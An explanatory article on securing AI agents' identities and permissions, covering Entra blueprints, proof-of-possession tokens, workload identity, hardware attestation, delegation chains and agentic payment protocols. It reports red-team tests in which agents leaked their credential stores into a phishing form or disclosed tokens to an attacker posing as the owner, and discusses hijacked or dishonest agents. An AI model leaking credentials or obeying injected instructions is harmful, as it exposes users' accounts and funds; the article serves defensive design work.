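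A company needs a list of its agents before it can review their accounts. Entra's administration pages show the blueprints and agent identities in a tenant. For each agent, the list should record the sponsor, the task, the blueprint's owners and whether the blueprint comes from outside the tenant. To find an agent's full permissions, staff also have to check what the blueprint allows it to inherit and what an administrator has approved for the blueprint principal. EntraFalcon, a free tool from Compass Security, runs these checks and flags risky combinations.

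The next step is to decide which agents can share a blueprint. Bertram recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, which separates agents that a single theft should not be able to compromise together. The shop might put a boundary between agents that handle money and agents that write product descriptions. The table shows how this would work for the software company with 1,000 agents in 40 shops, assuming each shop uses five agents for each of five kinds of task.

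| How the software company divides its agents | Number of blueprints | Agents that one stolen credential opens | Shops affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blueprint for everything | 1 | 1,000 | 40 |
| One for each kind of task | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| One for each shop | 40 | 25 | 1 |
| One for each kind of task in each shop | 200 | 5 | 1 |

Dividing agents by shop reduces the damage most relative to the extra work. The last arrangement reduces it further, but the company must then protect and replace 200 credentials. These figures assume that the thief gets only one credential. Having 200 blueprints is no safer than having one if the company keeps all their credentials in the same file.

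### Restricting who can add credentials

Separate blueprints also give little protection against someone who can add a credential to any of them. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to find out who has this kind of power over agents' accounts. The 60 that succeeded included every action it tried on a blueprint as the blueprint's owner, an Agent ID Administrator or an AI Administrator. Certain permissions give an application similar power. Sponsors could only add more sponsors, so a company can make someone responsible for an agent without letting that person take it over.

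Datadog recommends restricting the Agent ID Administrator role and the permissions that allow changes to blueprint credentials, but it doesn't mention AI Administrators or owners. A company that followed only Datadog's list would leave open two of the routes that Compass Security found. The few people who keep these powers need strong sign-in protection, because an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can reach every agent that person controls.

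The company should also stop using secrets for its blueprints. Datadog notes that Microsoft advises against secrets for privileged blueprints and recommends certificates or short-lived credentials that the platform issues to running software.

### Reviewing outside blueprints

Approving an outside blueprint effectively gives its publisher the permissions that its agents receive. Datadog suggests asking whether the company can create its own version of the blueprint instead, which would keep the credentials under the company's control. If it can't, an administrator should confirm the publisher's identity through a separate channel and refuse any permission the task doesn't need. For example, an agent that answers delivery questions doesn't need permission to change other applications.

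Limiting who may approve outside blueprints would make BluePhishing harder, but an attacker could still deceive the remaining approvers. Proofpoint advises companies to search for a suspicious blueprint by its permanent identifier, which is more reliable than the name its publisher chose.

### Log entries to watch

| Log entry | What it may reveal | What the company could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new credential on a blueprint or application | Someone preparing to sign in as its agents | Credentials that an outside publisher adds in its own tenant |
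| A new owner of a blueprint or service principal | Someone gaining the power to add credentials | Misuse that looks like routine administration |
| Approval of an outside blueprint | Consent phishing | An attacker's blueprint with a plausible name |
| A new agent identity | An outside publisher creating agents that nobody asked for | Permissions that the agent inherits |
| A blueprint signing in with a secret | A credential that a thief could copy | Secrets that nobody has used yet |

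Entra records a new credential under "Update application – Certificates and secrets management" whether it belongs to a blueprint or an ordinary application, so staff have to look up which one changed. They have to make a similar check when someone adds an owner. Silverfort points out that its own test looked like normal administration unless someone noticed that a manager of agents had changed an account that didn't belong to an agent.

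Companies can't yet rely on Microsoft's automatic alerts to detect unusual agent behaviour. In July 2026 Datadog found that Microsoft's documentation described all its risk detections for agents as offline. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* scheduled the protection for release between early July and early August, for customers with certain subscriptions. A company that has the protection should create a harmless test agent and check whether unusual behaviour raises an alert.

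If an intruder adds a credential to a supplier's blueprint, no alert in the shop's tenant can reveal it. The shop will see only the sign-ins that follow, under the names of agents it has approved. It should therefore require suppliers to report such intrusions promptly, and limit the outside agents' permissions so that it could tolerate the damage done before a late report.

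## Proving which software holds the key

An agent that can read its passwords and tokens can also send them to the wrong place, so a supplier's agents can leak their credentials without a break-in. A shop that accepts any valid token can't tell the supplier's agent from a stranger who received the token by accident. The shop needs evidence that the sender holds a key nobody else has, and that the software holding the key is the software the shop approved.

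### An agent that typed its credentials into a form

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe a leak of this kind in a test at Okta, a company that sells identity management. Their team built a mock website for a maker of homemade pies, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details. When they told an agent to complete the form, it filled the email field with its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub. Its standing instructions mentioned that it could use a credential management tool, but nobody had told it to reveal any credentials.

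The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that works with various language models. Here it ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual content restrictions. The test shows that an agent can leak everything without an attacker's help, but Kirk and Daly give no failure rate. A company would also be unwise to give such a model its passwords.

Better-protected models were more careful but not reliable. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed its credentials. Another agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account, then immediately warned that the token was no longer safe. In another test, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the owner's chat account. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that a token should not appear in the chat, but after a restart erased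 its memory of the conversation, it disclosed the token there.

Kirk and Daly conclude that companies should limit what agents can reach instead of relying on the model's caution. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a stricter draft by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, bars the language model from any access to the agent's credentials.

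An operator can follow this rule by splitting the agent in two. The model generates a request for a customer's order history, and a separate component, whose memory the model can't read, adds the credential to the request and sends it. Bu (2026) points out in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* that this component can also enforce narrower rules if an attacker's text has manipulated the model. A model without access to the credentials could not have typed them into Okta's form.

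### Tokens that don't work without a key

Even with this split, the token travels with every request, so it can leak from a log, or a dishonest service can use it elsewhere. Proof of possession makes a copied token useless. The authorisation server links each token to a public key, and services accept the token only from a sender that proves it holds the matching private key.

One way to do this is mutual TLS, which checks the agent's key once per connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, explains how to link a token to that key. The agent presents a certificate containing its public key, and the authorisation server can put a hash of the certificate (a short code computed from it) into the token. Any service that later receives the token must compare this hash with the hash of the certificate on the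 current connection, and refuse the request if they differ.

Mutual TLS suits connections inside a company better than requests that pass through relays, and few public services seem to offer it. API Evangelist, which catalogues online programming interfaces, found only thirteen providers that declared support for it in August 2026.

The alternative, DPoP, puts the proof into the request itself. In the standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the agent signs a small statement for each request. It covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Suppose a thief finds the refund agent's token in a log:

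- If the thief sends only the token, the payment system refuses it because there is no proof.
- If the thief signs a proof with his own key, the signature is valid, but the key is not the one linked to the token.
- If the thief also copied one of the agent's proofs, it works only for the same method and address, and only until it is too old. A payment system that remembers identifiers will refuse it as a repeat.

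DPoP does not sign the contents of a request, so a payment system that doesn't check proof identifiers for reuse might accept a copied proof with a different refund amount. A valid token that arrives with the wrong key is a strong sign of theft. The shop should cancel that token and find out where it leaked.

These methods fail if the private key is stored next to the token. Had Okta's agent kept such a key in its credential store, it would probably have typed the key into the form too. A security chip can prevent copying by producing signatures without releasing the key. Hostile code on the same machine can still request signatures from the chip, and Fett and colleagues see no practical defence against this within DPoP. Such code could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker for later use, unless the service requires each proof to include a nonce it has just issued.

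### A credential for a running program

Proof of possession shows that the sender has the key, but not which program is using it. It also doesn't cover how the program gets its first credential. If an administrator copies a secret onto the machine, someone can steal that secret. With workload identity, the platform that runs the program identifies it and issues a short-lived credential. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose", which may run as several copies.

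The most established system is SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials, along with SPIRE, the software that implements it. For the shop's refund agent, it works like this:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the properties its process should have, such as a particular container image (the package that holds a program and its files).
2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE helper program on the same machine for a credential. It doesn't present a password.
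3. The helper finds out from the operating system and the cloud platform which user account the process runs under and which image it came from.
4. If these match the registration, SPIRE issues a credential in the agent's name. It repeats the check and issues a new credential before the old one expires.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a rogue program on the same machine can't get the refund agent's credential just by requesting it, because the program has the wrong properties. An attacker who controls the operating system has a better chance, because the helper relies on what that system reports.

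A thief can use a stolen short-lived credential until it expires if it is a bearer token, as one of SPIFFE's credential formats is. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) describes formats that also require proof of possession. WIMSE is the IETF working group standardising workload identity across clouds and companies.

Kasselman and colleagues apply this work to agents. Under their draft, every agent gets exactly one identifier and a credential that expires. They call permanent API keys an "antipattern". The system that issues the credential should assess the agent's software and surroundings at each renewal, but each company can choose what evidence to require. WIMSE had adopted the draft by 9 September 2026, according to the record for the original version.

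At the group's July meeting, one participant did not believe that all agents are workloads, and another said that the draft conflated definitions, according to the IETF's notes. The first objection seems right for some of the shop's visitors. The operator of an assistant in a customer's own browser, like Perplexity's Comet, controls no platform that could identify the assistant. The objection is weaker for agents that run on a company's servers, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the technology company Block already uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

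Platforms that run many agents for each customer need another variation. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an author at Anthropic, proposes that the platform sign a statement for each agent, which the agent exchanges for an access token. A service can then tell the agents apart, but it has to trust the platform not to mix them up.

Workload identity is probably enough for the shop's refund agent, because the shop controls the machine and chooses the software. It is weaker evidence about a supplier's agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model on a machine that somebody has tampered with.

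### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier's operating system or administrators. The supplier runs the agent in an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The enclave computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads and signs a report containing that hash.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties to such a check. The following example identifies those parties for a supplier's agent that answers delivery questions from the shop's customers.

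| Role in the standard | Who fills it here |
|---|---|
| Attester | The supplier's enclave, which produces the report |
| Endorser | The hardware maker, which vouches for the enclave's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The supplier, which states the measurement of the approved version |
| Verifier | A service that checks the report for the shop |
| Relying party | The shop's order system, which decides whether to give access |

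The shop should obtain the approved measurement when it reviews the supplier's software, and accept changes only after another review. If the verifier took the latest value from the supplier's website, an intruder there could change both the program and the approved value.

The check then runs as follows:

1. The supplier starts the agent, and the enclave measures the software as it loads.
2. The agent's software generates a pair of keys inside the enclave, and the private key never leaves it.
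3. The agent asks for access to the shop's orders, and the verifier replies with a new nonce.
4. The enclave signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the agent's public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature using the hardware maker's certificate. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurement with the approved value.
6. If everything matches, the shop issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

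The shop now knows that this key belongs to a program it approved. An intruder on the supplier's network could try to get around the check in several ways.

| What the intruder sends | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of yesterday's report | Yesterday's nonce | Refused |
| A report from a changed program | A different measurement | Refused |
| That report, edited to show the approved measurement | A signature that no longer matches | Refused |
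| A new report from the real agent, along with the intruder's own key | The real agent's key in the report | Refused |

An intruder could present the real enclave's attestation report as its own if the report left out the agent's public key. A nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the intruder could pass the nonce to the enclave and return the answer. In July, two engineers proposed to WIMSE that agents carry attestation reports in their request headers. A participant objected that the evidence must be connected to the session and mentioned a known vulnerability, according to the IETF's notes. One of the engineers replied that a unique nonce ties the report to the request. A nonce shows that the report is recent, but the verifier still needs the key to know who is presenting it.

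The shop and the verifier also have to agree on who checks the nonce. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) allows either to do it. If each leaves it to the other, an old report will pass the check.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a working version of these checks. They ran OpenClaw agents in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves behind a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages and actions. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the report 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. The verifier caught every change. This confirms that they built the checks correctly, but they did not try to break into the enclave.

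### What a measurement covers

Jin and colleagues left the agent out of the measurement so that its developer could keep it secret. The model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so the enclave didn't measure it either. The enclave's report proves that a response passed through a particular guardrail, but not which agent or model produced it. They warn developers not to advertise the report as proof of safety. One of their two guardrails recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, and a dishonest developer can study the guardrail's public code for ways around it.

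An enclave could measure more of an agent than this, but some parts change too often for anyone to approve them in advance.

| Part of the agent | Can the shop approve it in advance? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes | The program may load other files later |
| Model weights | Yes, if the model runs in an enclave | The same weights behave differently under other instructions |
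| Standing instructions | Yes, until the supplier edits them | A customer's message may contain conflicting ones |
| Tools | Yes, if their code is also in the enclave | A remote service behind a tool may change |
| Memory | No, because it changes with each conversation | An attacker's text may stay in it |
| Messages and web pages | No | They may contain an attacker's instructions |

A hash of the model's weights lets the shop identify exactly which file the agent uses, but not predict how the model will behave. Any change to the weights, whether a harmless improvement or sabotage, produces a completely different hash. The hash is still useful if someone has tested that exact model, because the supplier can't secretly replace it with a cheaper one.

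A supplier may also refuse to show the shop its code, and then the shop can't tell what the program behind the approved measurement does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that an auditor inspect the code and publish the findings with the code's hash. The shop can then confirm that the running program is the audited one without reading the code. This assurance depends on the quality of the audit, and every new version needs a new audit.

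*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) extends the comparison to an agent's settings. Just before each run, the system checks the model, the approved tools and a hash of the standing instructions, and stops the agent if any of them has changed. This catches changes that a single measurement at start-up would miss. The system exists so far only as a simulation. It doesn't measure the machine or the program files, and it produces no signed report that an outside shop could check.

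Tools can also change during a run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can silently acquire new ones. One of its proposals for confirming which model ran is to run the declared model again on recorded inputs and compare the outputs, which requires no enclave. The evidence is only approximate, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. A mathematical proof that the declared model produced the output would be stronger, but Jin and colleagues describe the computation required for such proofs as prohibitive.

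None of these measurements would reveal that a customer's message had hijacked the delivery agent. The approved program is still running with the approved model and instructions, so the enclave signs the same measurement as before. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes checking whether the observed actions of agents on supercomputers fit the jobs they have permission to do. The shop could likewise raise an alarm when the delivery agent tries to issue a refund. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines attestation with records of an agent's actions, which should help investigators afterwards.

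### Updates and old measurements

Every update changes the measurement, so the verifier needs the new value before the supplier releases the new version. Suppose version 8 fixes a security flaw in version 7, and the supplier takes from Monday to Thursday to update all its machines. The verifier has to accept both versions until then. If it doesn't stop accepting version 7 on Thursday, an intruder can keep running the flawed version and pass every check. A token issued to version 7 late on Wednesday would also remain valid until it expired, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

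A new report can also contain an old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take its measurements at start-up and sign them much later, so the nonce proves only that the signature is new. If an attacker uses a flaw to alter the program in memory after it loads, the report may still show the approved value. The supplier can limit this risk by regularly restarting its agents from the approved files, though the attacker may be able to use the same flaw again.

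### What a report reveals

An attestation report can help an attacker as well as a shop, because it may show that a machine runs outdated software with a known weakness. It may also identify a device or its user, which matters little for a supplier's server but more for an assistant on a customer's phone.

The supplier can limit who sees the report. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the agent sends its report to the verifier and shows the shop only the signed result. In a "background check", the agent gives the report to the shop, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport reveals less to the shop, and the agent can show the same result to other shops. But the result is older each time the agent reuses it, so the shop should limit how old it can be. Some methods also let a personal device prove it belongs to a large approved group without revealing which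 member it is.

### Trusting the hardware maker

The whole check depends on the enclave's signing key. An attacker who copies that key in the factory or extracts it from a chip can forge a signed report with any measurement, and the verifier will accept it.

The shop therefore has to trust whoever makes the enclave and issues its key. In Jin and colleagues' system, Amazon does both and also owns the machines. Attestation can protect the shop from a dishonest supplier in that system, but not from a dishonest Amazon. Many companies already trust their cloud provider this much, so they may not see this as an extra risk.

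Researchers have published many attacks on enclaves. Some exploit flaws in the enclave's software or processor. Others require access to the machine, and either infer secrets from its power use or disrupt its power supply to cause errors. According to the IETF, a participant at the July WIMSE meeting asked the group to consider the many attestation vulnerabilities with high severity scores.

A forged report may look perfect, so the shop is more likely to notice indirect signs, such as one enclave's key appearing in several places at once. The verifier should refuse hardware that lacks the maker's latest security updates and reject any key the maker has withdrawn. Birkholz and colleagues add that a verifier can choose to accept only particular devices instead of everything one manufacturer makes. The shop could approve only machines in a data centre it trusts, where the hardware would be harder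 for an attacker to reach.

### What attestation costs

Jin and colleagues found that generating a report took about 0.1 seconds and checking one took 0.005 seconds. Running the agent and its guardrail in the enclave slowed them by 25% to 38%. In one test, the average response time rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Response times varied a great deal, so these percentages are rough.

The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, while a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw cost $0.0104. Over 30 days, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, or 18.5 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the machine's larger size, which is necessary because the enclave keeps the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. A supplier that already rents machines of that size would see a much smaller increase.

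Frequent checks add little expense. If the shop required a new report every hour from each of 25 agents, the supplier would generate 600 reports a day, using about one minute of computing time. The larger expense is probably the staff time for reviewing each new version and updating the approved measurements. For an agent that only answers delivery questions, the shop might reasonably settle for workload identity and narrow permissions. It has a better reason to require attestation from a supplier whose agent can move money.

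## Checking on whose behalf an agent acts

Suppose a customer tells a shop that she never ordered the $400 coffee machine on her card statement. The order came through her account, from software with a valid key. To settle the dispute, the shop needs to know whether she sent an agent and what she allowed it to buy.

### Two log entries for one disputed order

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a customer. In impersonation, the agent looks exactly like the customer to every service that receives its token. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the agent and the customer.

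Impersonation with a token is still safer than handing over a password, because the server that issues the token can limit it to a few permissions or a single use. Unlike delegation, however, impersonation leaves a log that doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

| Log entry for the coffee machine | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whose authority) | The customer | The customer |
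| Actor (who used it) | Absent | The shopping assistant |
| Permission | Place orders | Place orders |
| Whom the shop can ask | The customer | The customer and the assistant's operator |

With the first entry, the shop can't tell whether the customer forgot the order, her assistant misunderstood her, or a thief used her account. With the second, the shop can ask the assistant's operator for a record of her instructions. Neither entry proves that she wanted this machine, since she may have asked only for a price comparison while the token allowed purchases.

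The delegation record may also affect who is liable. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that agency law can hold people responsible for what their agents do if the agents reasonably appear to have authority, even if nobody granted it. The paper says it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents. A delegation record at least lets the shop check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

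### How token exchange works

Token exchange lets a program trade a token it has for one that suits its next task. The program sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person who wants the task done, and optionally an actor token, which represents whoever will do it. The program can also specify where it will use the new token and which permissions it needs.

The server checks the tokens and decides what to issue. Only impersonation is possible without an actor token. If there is an actor token, the server can name both the customer and the agent in the new token, using the `sub` field for the customer and the `act` field for the agent. The subject token may also contain a `may_act` field, which identifies who is allowed to act for the customer. The server can use this field to reject an agent she never chose.

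A program can easily request more access than it needs. Each permission in a token applies at every service the token covers, so a token with two permissions and three services grants six combinations. Jones and colleagues recommend limiting the number of services a program requests.

An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the customer cancels her grant at noon, a one-hour token issued at 11:59 may keep working until 12:59. A server can cancel the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it.

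### A chain from the customer to a payment service

Suppose another customer has bought a dishwasher and asks her assistant to have it installed when she is free, for at most $120. The assistant passes the job to another company's booking agent, which finds an installer for $95 and instructs a payment service. All of them trust the same authorisation server, and the customer is the subject of every token.

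| Who uses the token, and where | What it permits | Actors named, latest first | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, at the authorisation server | Read her calendar, book an installer, pay up to $120 | Assistant | 1 hour |
| The assistant, at the booking agent | Book an installer, pay up to $120 | Assistant | 10 minutes |
| The booking agent, at the payment service | Pay this installer $95, once | Booking agent, assistant | 1 minute |

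The booking agent never gets access to the calendar, and the payment service receives a token that works only for this payment. Jones and colleagues suggest giving tokens limited permissions and short lifetimes but leave the policy to the server, which has to refuse a booking agent that asks for more permissions than it received. The server and the payment service also have to agree on how to express a $95 limit, because each service defines its own permissions.

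The payment service must base its decision on the customer and the latest actor. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so distrust of the assistant is not a valid reason for the payment service to refuse the payment. The authorisation server has to stop a distrusted assistant earlier, when someone tries to exchange its token.

### How one agent can pass for another

The booking agent receives the second token in the table, which names the assistant as the actor. Suppose this is a bearer token that the server has wrongly made valid at the payment service too. The booking agent could then skip the exchange and send the token straight to the payment service, which would log a payment of up to $120 by the assistant. A dishonest booking agent could pay an accomplice this way, and the assistant's operator would get the blame.

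Every field in the token is genuine, so nobody has forged anything. The `act` field records the agent the server issued the token for, which may not be the agent presenting it. A payment under the assistant's name from the booking agent's network address might still reveal the fraud.

The server can prevent this by making each token valid at only one service and binding it to its holder's key. The server should also authenticate every program that requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

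Two proposals try to make these chains more reliable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have the necessary parts but no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for someone. It proposes that tokens identify the registered program, the principal and the actor separately, and that the same key-binding rules apply to several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the chain's history, noting that services have no common rules for extending a chain, checking it or deciding how much of it to reveal. Both are drafts, so a shop that needs to verify a whole chain today has to arrange this privately with the companies involved.

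### What each payment scheme signs

The shop is more likely to encounter a stranger's agent through a payment scheme, which can give separate companies the common rules they lack. The three main schemes differ in who signs what.

| Scheme | Who signs | What the shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved signs each request | The agent's signature, and whether it covers browsing or paying |
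| Mastercard's Agent Pay | An agent that Mastercard has approved signs its requests | The agent's signature, then a payment token in the ordinary card fields |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The shop signs the basket, and the customer signs either the basket or limits on what the agent may buy | That the basket is the one it signed and fits the customer's limits |

Visa vets an agent before giving it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests in the web format already described, and the shop gets the matching public key from Visa's registry. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) ties each signature to one shop's site and to the page the agent is using. With the customer's consent, the agent can also send an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a stored card.

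Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how the company checks these requests on behalf of shops. Cloudflare confirms that the signature is current, that its nonce has not been used before and that its label matches what the agent is doing. An agent needs one label to browse and another to pay, so nobody can use a signature for a product page to authorise a purchase. The check for repeated nonces makes these signatures harder to replay than the ordinary signed requests Cloudflare accepts.

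In the coffee machine dispute, this basic check would show that an approved agent asked to pay, but not that the customer had signed anything. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures for recognising the customer and making the payment, so the shop should keep those with the order as well.

Mastercard has tried to let shops verify agents without any new programming. According to Mastercard, the company that relays the shop's traffic checks the agent's signature, and the agent then enters a special token in the existing payment form. The shop then knows that the agent is approved and the payment is valid, but not what the customer asked for.

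Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to fill that gap. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, said in March that the company would build it into Agent Pay in the coming months.

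### A purchase with the customer absent

AP2 produces the most detailed evidence of the three, because the customer's own limits are part of what the shop and the payment companies check. It calls a signed authorisation a mandate. If the customer is present, she approves the final basket. If she isn't, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The customer tells her assistant that she wants a coffee machine for up to $400 from either of two shops.
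2. A trusted screen, which must not be under a language model's control, shows her these limits. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs two "open" mandates. One covers the shops and goods, and the other covers the budget and payment method. Both contain the assistant's public key.
3. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents.
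4. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket with its own key.
5. The company that holds the customer's payment details checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The shop doesn't receive the payment mandates, so it doesn't have to learn the customer's maximum budget. It also can't enforce that budget, so it relies on the payment companies to do so.

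| What goes wrong | Who can detect it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses a shop that is not on the list | The shop | Refused |
| The basket costs $450 | The payment companies | Refused |
| Someone alters the basket after the assistant signs | The shop, because the hash no longer matches | Refused |
| A thief copies the open mandates | The shop and payment companies, because the thief lacks the assistant's key | Refused |
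| The assistant picks a $390 machine that doesn't take the customer's capsules | Nobody, unless she specified the capsules | Accepted |
| The assistant uses the same open mandates at both shops at once | Possibly nobody in time | Perhaps accepted twice |

The last row is a weak point. AP2's designers treat any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. Yet AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on a rule that the assistant must not present another open mandate until it gets a rejection for the previous one, which a hijacked assistant could ignore. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites a proposed fix by Lan and colleagues that enforces single use even when several requests arrive at once. The payment companies seem best placed to enforce single use, because they see the requests from both shops.

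AP2 also lets the assistant's operator sign a mandate on the customer's behalf. The mandate is then the operator's claim that the customer approved the limits, which is weaker evidence in a dispute with that operator. The shop should therefore record whose key signed each mandate.

### Present versions and use

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's documentation now describes version 0.2. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop shared standards from two initial contributions, AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Visa's protocol, which launched in October 2025, was not one of them. Its getting-started page gives no version number.

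Agents still make very few purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. But its chief executive called the business "very small" and expected it to remain so through the next year. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not say how many involved agents.

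Agents account for 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value, according to research that Mastercard cited in July. The figures cover all purchases through agents, so they don't show how many used any of these schemes. Visa is trying to prepare more businesses for them, and in November it announced plans to open its European Agentic Ready programme to shops and payment companies, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

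### A delegation that the customer signs

South and colleagues proposed something similar to a mandate before these schemes appeared, but for any task. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from an OpenID provider, such as Google, and identifies the customer.
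- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token states what this assistant may do for this customer and when the permission ends. The customer signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens.

The shop checks that all three are valid and belong together. If someone pairs the customer's delegation token with another agent's ID token, the reference doesn't match. In token exchange, by contrast, the shop relies on the authorisation server to confirm that the customer delegated anything.

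South and colleagues also think a language model is too unreliable to enforce a customer's instruction, such as "reorder my coffee, but nothing expensive". Instead, a model would translate it into exact rules, perhaps one product, a $30 limit and the saved delivery address. The customer would review the rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. A malicious web page that deceived the assistant still could not raise the limit.

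The model may misread the customer's instruction when translating it into rules, and the customer may overlook the error. An attacker could also try to manipulate the model while it writes the rules. South and colleagues leave tests of its reliability to later work.

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, with South as first author. The paper favours explicit delegation over impersonation. According to the paper, existing standards are adequate for simple agents within one organisation, but not for agents that work across organisations or pass tasks to one another.

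NIST has collected public comments on its planned project on agent identity and authorisation. The project covers only agents that companies run themselves, so even if it succeeds, the shop will still need the payment schemes or a private agreement to check a stranger's agent.

### Approval without reading

A signed grant is only as reliable as the customer's review of it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get frequent requests approve them without reviewing them properly. An administrator can make the same mistake and approve a malicious blueprint.

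They recommend fixed rules for routine actions, so that the customer has to decide only about unusual or sensitive ones. This should reduce the number of approval requests, but someone still has to decide which actions are sensitive, and a harmful action wrongly classed as routine can go through without her approval. AP2's trusted screen prevents the assistant from misrepresenting what the customer is signing, but she can still sign without reading it.

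It is probably safer to assume that many customers won't read the request and to limit how much money a careless approval can lose. A mandate for one purchase of up to $400 from two named shops limits the loss much better than a general permission to place orders. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

### What a chain reveals

A delegation record can disclose more than a service needs. In the dishwasher example, the payment service learns which assistant the customer uses, although this has no bearing on whether to pay the installer. An OpenID provider may learn even more, because it can see every service the customer's agents sign in to. South and colleagues suggest giving the customer a different pseudonym at each service, or using credentials that reveal only selected facts without involving the provider each time.

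Prasad and colleagues offer chains that disclose every actor, some of them or only the latest. Fourez likewise says that Verifiable Intent shares only the information each party needs. But if some actors are hidden, the payment service would have less evidence when something goes wrong. It would have to get the missing names from the authorisation server, so the server needs to keep its records for as long as customers can dispute a payment.

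In AP2, payment companies receive a hash of the basket instead of its contents. If the shop's signature were always the same for identical baskets, a payment company could compute the hashes of likely baskets in advance and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires a signature method that includes a random value, so even identical baskets have different hashes.

### Vague wishes

Many customers send an agent to shop before they know exactly what they want. Visa (2026) tested how well 22 AI models handle this, giving each model 15 shopping tasks and three attempts at each task, for 990 runs in all. In one task, a customer wanted a television and mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended. The model had to ask questions to find out the customer's budget and which features they needed.

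Visa counted 42.8% of the models' runs as failures, and 54% of those failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of those products may have suited the customer, because a model also failed if it didn't uncover every requirement. The best models passed 82.2% of their runs, so the results depend heavily on the choice of model.

Visa did not test signed mandates, but a mandate that specified only a budget and a product type would not have stopped most of these mistakes. AP2 lets the shop or the payment company report an unresolved limit and bring the customer back to approve the final basket. This helps only when the customer's need is written into the mandate as a limit that someone can check.

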